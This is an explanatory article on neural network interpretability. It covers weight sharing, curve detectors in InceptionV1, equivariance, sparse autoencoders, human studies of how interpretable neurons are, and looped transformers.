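| Experts kept | Points lost by a standard model | Points lost by EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 | about 1 |
| 12.5% | about 15 | about 3 |

The full models score about 42% on one of the two exams, where guessing would give 25%, so a ten-point drop there removes more than half of their advantage over guessing. EMO's experts fell into groups for subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's groups reflected types of word, such as prepositions. With all its experts, EMO performed about as well as the standard model, though slightly worse on some tests. In a preliminary experiment, training 32 of the experts further on their own and then putting them back improved the full model.

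This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have functional modules that people can remove or replace. It supports the view that networks need the right training to form separable modules, because the standard model had the same architecture and training text, but its experts could not work without the others. The modules are still far too large to understand directly. A quarter of EMO's experts together contain several billion parameters, and each expert is a network with no smaller modules inside it.

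## What weight sharing in convolutional networks makes easier to understand

The network that Csordás and colleagues trained learned addition twice because it had no easy way to use one adder in two places. Convolutional networks solve this problem for images by applying the same weights at every position, so a detector that works in one part of a picture works in every other part. The weights are still continuous and the neurons still nonlinear, but there are far fewer separate weights to explain. Some of the most detailed explanations of any trained network are of InceptionV1, a convolutional network.

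### One small filter, applied everywhere

A filter is a small grid of weights. A convolutional layer places the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the products, as an ordinary neuron does. It then moves the grid along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. For a 3 × 3 filter and a grey image, the total at row r and column c is

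z(r, c) = b + the sum, over all u and v from −1 to 1, of w(u, v) × x(r + u, c + v)

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, w(u, v) is the weight u rows below and v columns to the right of the filter's centre, and b is the bias. After a ReLU, the results form a new grid called a feature map, which records where in the image the filter found its pattern.

Suppose each of the filter's three rows is −1, 0, 1 and the bias is zero. The filter then subtracts the three pixels on its left from the three on its right. Take an image with five identical rows of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The filter fits into four positions across the image, so each row of the feature map has four numbers:

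| Each row of the image | Each row of totals | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 3 3 | 0 0 3 3 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 −3 −3 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

The filter detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. In the second image, the edge is one pixel further to the right, and so is the response. This property is called shift equivariance and can be written as f(Sx) = S f(x), where x is the input image, S is the shift and f is the layer. The property can fail near the borders of the image, and it holds only for some shifts if the filter moves more than one pixel at a time.

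### What each restriction saves

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two restrictions. Each neuron receives input from only a small patch, and all neurons in a feature map have the same weights. InceptionV1's first layer shows how many weights each restriction saves. Its input is a 224 × 224 pixel colour image, with three numbers per pixel. Its 7 × 7 filters move two pixels at a time and produce 64 feature maps of 112 × 112.

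| Connections | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every neuron receives the whole image | 120.8 billion |
| Every neuron receives a 7 × 7 patch, with its own weights | 118 million |
| Every neuron receives a 7 × 7 patch, with shared weights | 9,408 |

Local connections divide the number of weights by 1,024, and sharing divides it again by 12,544, the number of positions in a feature map.

Local connections also make a first-layer neuron easier to understand, because explaining why it was active requires only the 147 numbers in its patch. But without weight sharing, the 12,544 neurons in each map would have different weights, and an explanation of one might not apply to its neighbour. Weight sharing lets one explanation cover them all, so researchers usually count them as a single neuron.

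Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, consider weight sharing a large and neglected advantage that the study of convolutional networks has over neuroscience, since an animal's visual system has tens of thousands of shifted copies of each feature. Fully connected networks trained on images have a similar problem, because their first layer learns the same striped patterns in many different places. Transformers also share weights across positions, by applying the same block of neurons to every token, so weight sharing alone doesn't make a network easy to read.

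A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour of each pixel in its patch, so people can display it as a small colour picture of the pattern it detects. In later layers, the weights multiply feature maps instead of pixels. Olah (2020) points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that nobody can interpret those weights without first working out what the neurons on both sides of them respond to. Once researchers know that, they can also read the weights between two neurons as a picture. For example, a 5 × 5 grid of weights shows where the first neuron's feature has to appear, relative to the centre, to excite or inhibit the second.

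### Reading circuits in InceptionV1

Chris Olah's team, then at OpenAI, spent several years reading InceptionV1 in this way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims, which it calls speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights between features form understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It defines features as directions in a layer's activations, though in InceptionV1 a feature is often a single neuron. The team also found polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

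One of their circuits recognises dogs' heads. Over several layers, the network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron combines the pathways and responds to heads facing either way. The weights also specify positions, so that a neuron for a head with a neck, for example, responds to a head only on the correct side of the neck. As a test, Olah removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

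The team studied the curve detectors most closely. These are ten neurons in a fairly early layer, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation. Nobody trained them to do this, since the network's only task was to sort photographs into categories. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested them in several ways:

- They generated images to excite each neuron as strongly as possible, and always got curves.
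- They rotated photographs that excited one detector. Its activation gradually faded, and the detector for the next orientation took over.
- They drew artificial curves. The best ones raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. The patches that excited it most were curves in the right orientation.

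The results were less clear for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. When the researchers weighted each patch by how strongly it activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and a second visualisation revealed such curves in many of these patches. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore describes the neuron's function well but doesn't predict its exact activation.

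### How the network builds a curve detector

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced these ten neurons back through the earlier layers. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, according to Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*. It builds curves in stages:

1. The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle.
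2. The network combines these into rough line detectors.
3. The rough line detectors feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. Lines and early curves feed into the ten final detectors.

Most steps work in the same way. A short stretch of a large curve looks like a line or smaller curve tangent to it. The grid of weights from an early curve detector to a final one with the same orientation therefore has strong positive weights along the curve, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve.

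The slightly negative weights can help the final detector tell a single curve from a pattern of curves that repeats everywhere. In an invented example, a 5 × 5 grid has a weight of 1 at five positions along an arch and −0.2 at the other 20. An arch that activates the early detector only at those five positions gives a total of 5. A texture full of small curves, such as fish scales, might activate it at all 25 positions, but the total would be only 5 − 4 = 1.

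### Writing the circuit by hand

To check that they understood the circuit, the researchers rebuilt it from their explanation, without copying the trained weights. Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network with hundreds of neurons over five layers. When the team showed both networks drawn curves in a range of sizes and orientations, the handmade detectors responded approximately like the trained ones.

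Shah notes that the handmade version handled different colours and textures less well than the original. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, reports that inserting the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but gives no figure. The open problems Nanda lists include handling colour and measuring how much performance a better version could recover.

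The handmade network is a small-scale version of Lillicrap and Kording's test of understanding. It is stronger evidence than a circuit found by pruning because it was built from the explanation alone. Pruning keeps the trained weights, which can contain details that the explanation omits.

The curve circuit also illustrates Lillicrap and Kording's point about weak connections. Olah and colleagues write in *Zoom In* that they don't understand the role of the curve detectors' many smaller weights, some of which may provide the missing tolerance of colour and texture. The circuit contains less than 1% of InceptionV1's roughly 7 million parameters, and curves are among the simplest things the network recognises. The detectors' main function was clear at first glance, and the researchers expected to understand them in a week, but they spent months on them.

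By 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 or so neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers.

### Rotated copies that the network learned

The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has 50,000 parameters, but its description can be short because the circuit repeats itself. Convolution makes the network share weights between positions but not between orientations, so InceptionV1 had to learn ten separate curve detectors. Their weights are nearly rotated copies of one another. Olah and colleagues show in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* that this kind of repetition occurs throughout the early layers.

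Take four early curve detectors and four final ones, each set 90 degrees apart. Sixteen grids of weights connect them. If only the angle between the two detectors matters, four grids are enough, one each for angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the other 12 are rotated copies. In general, if T rotates a feature, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the grid of weights from feature a to feature b, and the grid on the right is turned by the same angle. In InceptionV1, the grids for matching orientations excite the final detector and those for opposite orientations inhibit it.

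Shah estimates that equivariance reduces the amount to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 parameters. Repetition across ten orientations would account for only a factor of ten, so the estimate presumably includes other repetition.

Many other features come in families. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, again in different orientations. Nobody had expected them, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Other families contain the same feature in different sizes or colours. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror images more common, as in the circuit that detects dogs' heads.

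The network can also combine a family into a neuron that responds regardless of orientation. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors for every direction, with positive weights for each on its own side of the centre. The network builds circle detectors of different sizes in the same way, from curve detectors of matching size, so one explanation again covers several circuits.

These symmetries are only approximate. The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations, which other neurons partly fill by responding to curves in two directions. One member of a family may also have a slightly different connection or an exception of its own. A researcher who explains one member and assumes that the rest are identical can miss these differences. Finding the families also takes a lot of work. With convolution, by contrast, the architecture guarantees that all the copies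 have the same weights.

### Building rotation into the architecture

Designers can extend that guarantee to rotations. *CNNs and Equivariance*, a two-part tutorial, explains a method that Taco Cohen and Max Welling published in 2016. In the simplest version, the network learns one filter and applies it in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. The edge detector above, rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, has the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, −1), and detects edges that are bright on top. The four feature maps therefore need nine weights instead of 36.

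In the next layer, a filter has a separate grid of weights for each of the four maps. To make a rotated copy of this filter, the program rotates each grid by a quarter turn and moves it to the map for the next orientation. Rotating the input image by a quarter turn also rotates the four maps and makes them exchange places, but otherwise leaves them unchanged.

Olah and colleagues used this kind of design to test their account of InceptionV1. They trained a new network on the same photographs as InceptionV1, with half its neurons in 16 rotated copies and the other half unable to distinguish orientations. If they had identified the natural families correctly, similar features should appear in the half with rotated copies. That half did learn to detect curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur, which supports their account. But the network's accuracy was "abysmal", which they attributed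 to not having tried to tune it, so the experiment doesn't show that the most readable design can also perform well.

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) found in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* that changing the input width by a single pixel can break the guarantee, leaving common designs only approximately equivariant. The cause is subsampling, which keeps only some positions. Suppose a layer keeps every second pixel in a row, starting with the first. In a row of five pixels, it keeps pixels 1, 3 and 5, and after a half turn it keeps the same three in reverse order. In a row of six, it keeps 1, 3 and 5, but after a half turn it keeps 6, 4 and 2. Edixhoven and colleagues show that networks can learn to exploit this difference and then do significantly worse on orientations missing from their training data.

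A built-in symmetry can also be wrong for the task. A classifier that ignores rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9. Romero and Lohit, in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, report that built-in symmetries improve performance on new data when the data share them and harm it otherwise. Data may also share a symmetry only partly, as when photographs contain tilted objects but few upside-down ones. They therefore let a network learn how much of each symmetry to keep. This suits the data better, but anyone interpreting the network then has to find out how much of each symmetry it kept.

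### The same few filters in many networks

Newer convolutional networks often use depthwise convolution, in which each filter processes only one feature map. A separate step then combines the maps at each position, without using neighbouring pixels. Researchers can therefore study which spatial patterns the network detects separately from how it combines them.

In 2024 Zahra Babaiee and colleagues sorted millions of trained depthwise filters by shape. Most fell into a few groups, at every depth of the network. One common shape is a bright spot with a dark surround, like the difference between two bell curves. The other common shapes resemble its slopes, which detect edges, or its curvature, which detects lines. The groups covered more than 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, and more than 95% in its successor.

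The same team reported in 2025 that a network trained on one set of images still performed well with frozen filters taken from a network trained on another. They then reduced the collection to eight basic filters, whose values the network could only scale or shift. Networks with these eight frozen filters classified more than 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the exact values of thousands of trained filters evidently matter little if the mixing weights can adapt to the replacements.

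This gives a researcher a short list of spatial patterns that applies to a whole network and perhaps to many networks. But the filters contain only a small fraction of the weights. A typical middle block of ConvNeXt has 384 feature maps, so its 7 × 7 filters have 18,816 weights, while the steps that mix the maps have about 1.2 million. These weights connect every feature map to every neuron in the block, as in a fully connected layer.

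## What weight sharing leaves hard to understand

Weight sharing reduces the number of different weights in a convolutional network, but not the number of inputs to each neuron. VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier from 2014, has layers that take in 512 feature maps of 28 × 28 positions and produce another 512. Each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch of all 512 maps, so each neuron has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs. The table compares such a layer with versions that lack one or both of convolution's restrictions.

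| Connections | Inputs per neuron | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron receives all the maps in full | 401,408 | 161 billion |
| Every neuron receives a 3 × 3 patch, with its own weights | 4,608 | 1.85 billion |
| Every neuron receives a 3 × 3 patch, with shared weights | 4,608 | 2.36 million |

The whole reduction in inputs comes from local connections. Weight sharing lets one explanation of a filter apply at 784 positions, but that explanation must account for six times as many inputs as a neuron in GPT-2 Small has.

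A patch has only nine positions, so most of the difficulty lies in how the filter combines the 512 input maps. The layer has a grid of nine weights for each pair of input and output maps, or 262,144 grids in total. Researchers can view each grid as a small picture, as Olah's team did for the curve detectors. But the neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input map can depend on the other 511.

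### Image neurons with several meanings

Weight sharing also doesn't stop a network from storing several features in one neuron. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the network has a copy of that neuron at every position. Cammarata found almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, despite weight sharing.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers, the part that Olah's team understood best. The team could not categorise one neuron in the second layer, but the autoencoder separated its activity into several features, including changes in brightness in various directions, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. Another neuron responded to object boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split its activity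 into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The autoencoders also found features that matched the known curve detectors, and new curve detectors for several of the orientations that no single neuron covered. They split one neuron that responds to curves in two directions into a detector for each direction and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error. When a stronger penalty forced the autoencoder to use fewer features at once, this feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which is consistent with that suspicion.

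Gorton offers these as examples and didn't systematically test how often they occur. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and a later check showed that many features span several branches. Gorton had studied one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers and notes that understanding the whole network will take more work.

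### Asking people to predict what a neuron does

A label such as "curve detector" can make a neuron seem better understood than it is. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore tested whether people could predict which images would activate a unit more. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, so participants could treat all the neurons that shared its weights as one unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

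With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million. They included vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a language model processes tokens. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

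The 80% figure also makes the models look easier to interpret than they are, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models. It fell almost to the level of guessing when the examples were computer-generated images instead of photographs. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is only a small part of what the unit does.

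In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images are. The program's scores for whole models correlated at 0.98 with the human scores, which allowed them to extend the comparison to 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and models that classified photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. One network's score rose steeply during the first pass through the training data, then declined while its accuracy improved.

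Convolutional layers scored slightly lower than linear layers, which have no spatial filters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because a vision transformer's linear layers also use the same weights for every patch.

Results from other studies are more mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability was usually lower in vision transformers and in small and less accurate convolutional networks, and that penalising dense activity improved it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that using a larger model of the same type mostly had little or no effect on the quality of heatmaps that mark the pixels behind a decision.

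Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the 2023 test. They repeated it with two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The transformer's original score is further above its new baseline, so the earlier ranking of the two architectures is unreliable.

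In their own test, participants saw examples of a feature from a sparse autoencoder, then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new image, so there were no wrong answers to eliminate. In a second version, participants described the feature in words. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, six vision transformers scored between 71 and 86. A model trained only to classify labelled photographs scored highest, above four general-purpose models trained in other ways.

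All six models use the same weights for every patch, so sharing can't explain the differences between them. The best predictor was locality, meaning how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one region of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. Clicking might be easier for concentrated features whatever they mean, but locality was also associated with better written descriptions. Six models are a small sample, though, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated activity and readability when comparing single units.

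### Limiting what each neuron sees

An earlier experiment tested the value of locality more directly, by changing how much of an image each neuron could see. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which look at only one position. As a result, even the last convolutional layer sees only small squares of the image, up to 33 pixels wide. The network, called a BagNet, scores every square for every category and averages the scores:

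score for a category = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_P) / P

Each s depends on only one of the P squares, so the effects of distant regions add. Suppose covering one wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2, and covering the other wheel, more than 33 pixels away, lowers it by 3. Covering both then lowers it by exactly 5. For the same reason, a picture of five loose wheels could get a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

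With 33-pixel squares, a BagNet's top five guesses included the right category for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. BagNets were also slower, processing 155 images a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which squares had produced a decision. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people pose for photographs holding the fish up. It mistook typewriters for handheld computers because of their keys.

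Ordinary networks were partly additive too. In VGG-16, parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, so adding up the effects of covering each part alone gave a fairly good prediction of the effect of covering them together. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

ResNet-50 and a BagNet share weights across positions in the same way, but only the BagNet's decisions are a sum over small regions, so locality matters more than sharing for this kind of decomposition. But nothing in the BagNet's design makes it easy to understand how the network processes each region. A deep network turns the 3,267 numbers in a 33×33-pixel colour region into 2,048 features before scoring them.

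### How a convolutional network learns where things are

A BagNet ignores where each square is in the image. Most convolutional networks can detect position, even though each layer uses the same weights everywhere. They surround each feature map with a border of zeros, called padding, so that filters can be centred on the outermost pixels, and filters can use these zeros to detect the edges.

Take a row of six bright pixels with a zero added at each end, and a filter that subtracts the left neighbour of each pixel from the right one:

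| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Padded row | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Totals | 1 0 0 0 0 −1 |
| After the ReLU | 1 0 0 0 0 0 |

The filter responds at the image's left edge, even though the image is the same everywhere. If a filter in the next layer copies each pixel's left neighbour, the row becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0. Each further layer can move the 1 another step inwards, so the outputs of later neurons can depend on their distance from the edge.

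Trained convolutional networks do contain information about position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested this by having a small network without padding predict positions from the feature maps of a trained VGG-16. The small network did much worse when VGG-16 had no padding either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that padding is the source of the position information, and found that this information helps in some tasks and hurts in others.

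Osman Semih Kayhan and Jan van Gemert showed in 2020 that networks can learn filters that respond only at particular places in an image. The filters can do this even far from the border, because neurons in later layers receive information from large areas. An explanation of a filter's weights holds at every position, but a description such as "detects vertical edges" may therefore hold only in part of the image.

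Subsampling causes a separate problem. The edge detector in the previous section gave the row 0 3 3 0 for one image, and 0 0 3 3 when the edge moved one pixel to the right. Many networks then shrink the map by keeping only the larger number in each pair, which turns the first row into 3 3 and the second into 0 3. The second result is not a shifted copy of the first, so a one-pixel shift gives later layers a different pattern. In 2019 Richard Zhang showed that blurring the map slightly before shrinking it reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

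### Whether flat networks discover convolution

Convolution is a structure that people designed. If fully connected networks learned it when trained on images, that would suggest that training can produce tidy, repeated parts without help. The evidence is that these networks can sometimes learn convolution, but only under special conditions.

In a 2019 paper, Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network for some time, then rewrote it as a fully connected network that computed the same function, with zeros for the missing connections and separate copies of the shared weights. They then continued training with every weight free to change. The network stayed close to its convolutional form and did better than a fully connected network trained from random weights. In some cases, it also did better than the convolutional network it came from. So a fully connected network can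 represent good solutions of this kind, and training can improve them, but ordinary training from random weights doesn't find them.

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) trained fully connected networks with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which helped them learn local connections. The networks reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for fully connected networks at the time.

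Convolution combines local connections with shared weights. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) penalises differences between weights, which encourages the network to reuse the same values. A fully connected network trained with this penalty learned small patterns and placed copies of them across the image. Its training photographs were heavily augmented, meaning that they were altered in various ways to create extra examples.

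The training images also affect whether a network learns local patterns. In 2022 Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained small fully connected networks on artificial images whose statistics they could control. Neurons developed local patterns that together covered the whole image, as in a convolutional layer, but only when the images had features such as sharp edges. The patterns did not appear when the networks were trained on random images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels.

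These results fit the view that networks can be decomposed only if they are trained in the right way. They also concern structure that is unusually easy to find in simple images, because the same edge can occur anywhere. Text has no equally obvious symmetry that would lead a network to divide its knowledge of grammar or chemistry in a particular way.

### The same weights for every token

Transformers similarly share their weights across tokens. GPT-2 Small can process up to 1,024 tokens at once, but weight sharing means a researcher has to explain one block of neurons in each layer instead of 1,024.

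A block of neurons in a transformer works like a convolutional layer with 1 × 1 filters. It processes one position at a time and mixes all 768 numbers at that position. It therefore lacks the spatial patterns that people can see in an image network, and consists entirely of dense mixing between channels, which weight sharing doesn't simplify. The attention heads move information between positions, but what they move depends on the text.

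### The same weights at every layer

A looped transformer goes further and applies the same layers several times in a row. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a model has p layers before the loop, k layers inside it and l after it, and goes round the loop d times, then

layers stored = p + k + l

layers executed = p + k·d + l

Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. When the loop runs 32 times, the model applies 132 layers in sequence using the weights of only eight.

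Repeating a simple step can still produce complicated behaviour. With a loop, the zigzag network that repeatedly folds a line in half needs only two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This turns both 0.25 and 0.75 into 0.5. After 20 passes, the graph of the output has more than half a million peaks, and a tiny difference between two inputs has usually doubled at every pass. The network can be described in one line, but a reader can't tell what it does to a particular number without running it. The example is extreme, but it shows why a small set of weights can still be hard to understand.

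In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found limited evidence that Huginn, a looped language model, works through a problem in visible steps, one per pass, as researchers had hoped such models would. They tracked when intermediate and final results appeared in its activations. How readable the activations were depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found a more orderly overall pattern. In three of the four models studied, including Huginn, the activations settled into a cycle in which each layer produced nearly the same output on every pass, though different layers produced different outputs. The fourth model, Ouro, behaved differently. Its activations kept drifting, and its behaviour changed when it ran for more passes than it had in training.

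Each pass also tended to go through the same stages as an ordinary transformer, such as mixing information between tokens and later refining its prediction of the next token. Someone who understood one pass might therefore understand many. But a pass that resembles an ordinary language model is presumably about as hard to understand as one. Huginn's way of mixing information also did not match that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

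Looping can make a network much easier to understand when the task repeats a step. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small transformers to follow a path around a ring of 16 points. Each model was given the links in random order and had to output the point reached after a given number of steps. One model applied the same four layers eight times, while the other had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters.

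At the looped model's usual training speed, it learned the task in all five runs, while the model with separate layers never did. When training was slower, the second model succeeded in four runs out of five, so the researchers could compare how the two solved the task. They trained simple classifiers to read the current point from the activations after each layer. For a path of four steps:

| Model | When the points became readable |
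|---|---|
| Looped | In order, a few layers apart, with the answer by layer 16 |
| Separate layers | None in the first 25 layers, then all four between layers 26 and 30 |

Swapping activations between runs with different starting points confirmed that the looped model relies on these intermediate points to reach its answer. Weight sharing clearly exposes the steps of the computation in this case. But the researchers knew the steps in advance, and for most of what a language model does, there is no known list of steps to check against.

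Even here, the number of steps the model takes in each pass through the loop depends on how many passes it has available. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also warns that one pass does not in general correspond to one step of the task, because a pass updates every position in the text at once.

Looped models may also be harder to test by ablation. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares them with models that gain layers gradually during training, and reports that fully looped models are less robust when researchers remove or reorder layers. Deleting a shared weight removes it from every pass. If that weight serves one function on the first pass and another on the tenth, deleting it disrupts both, and a researcher has to intervene on each pass separately to tell them apart.
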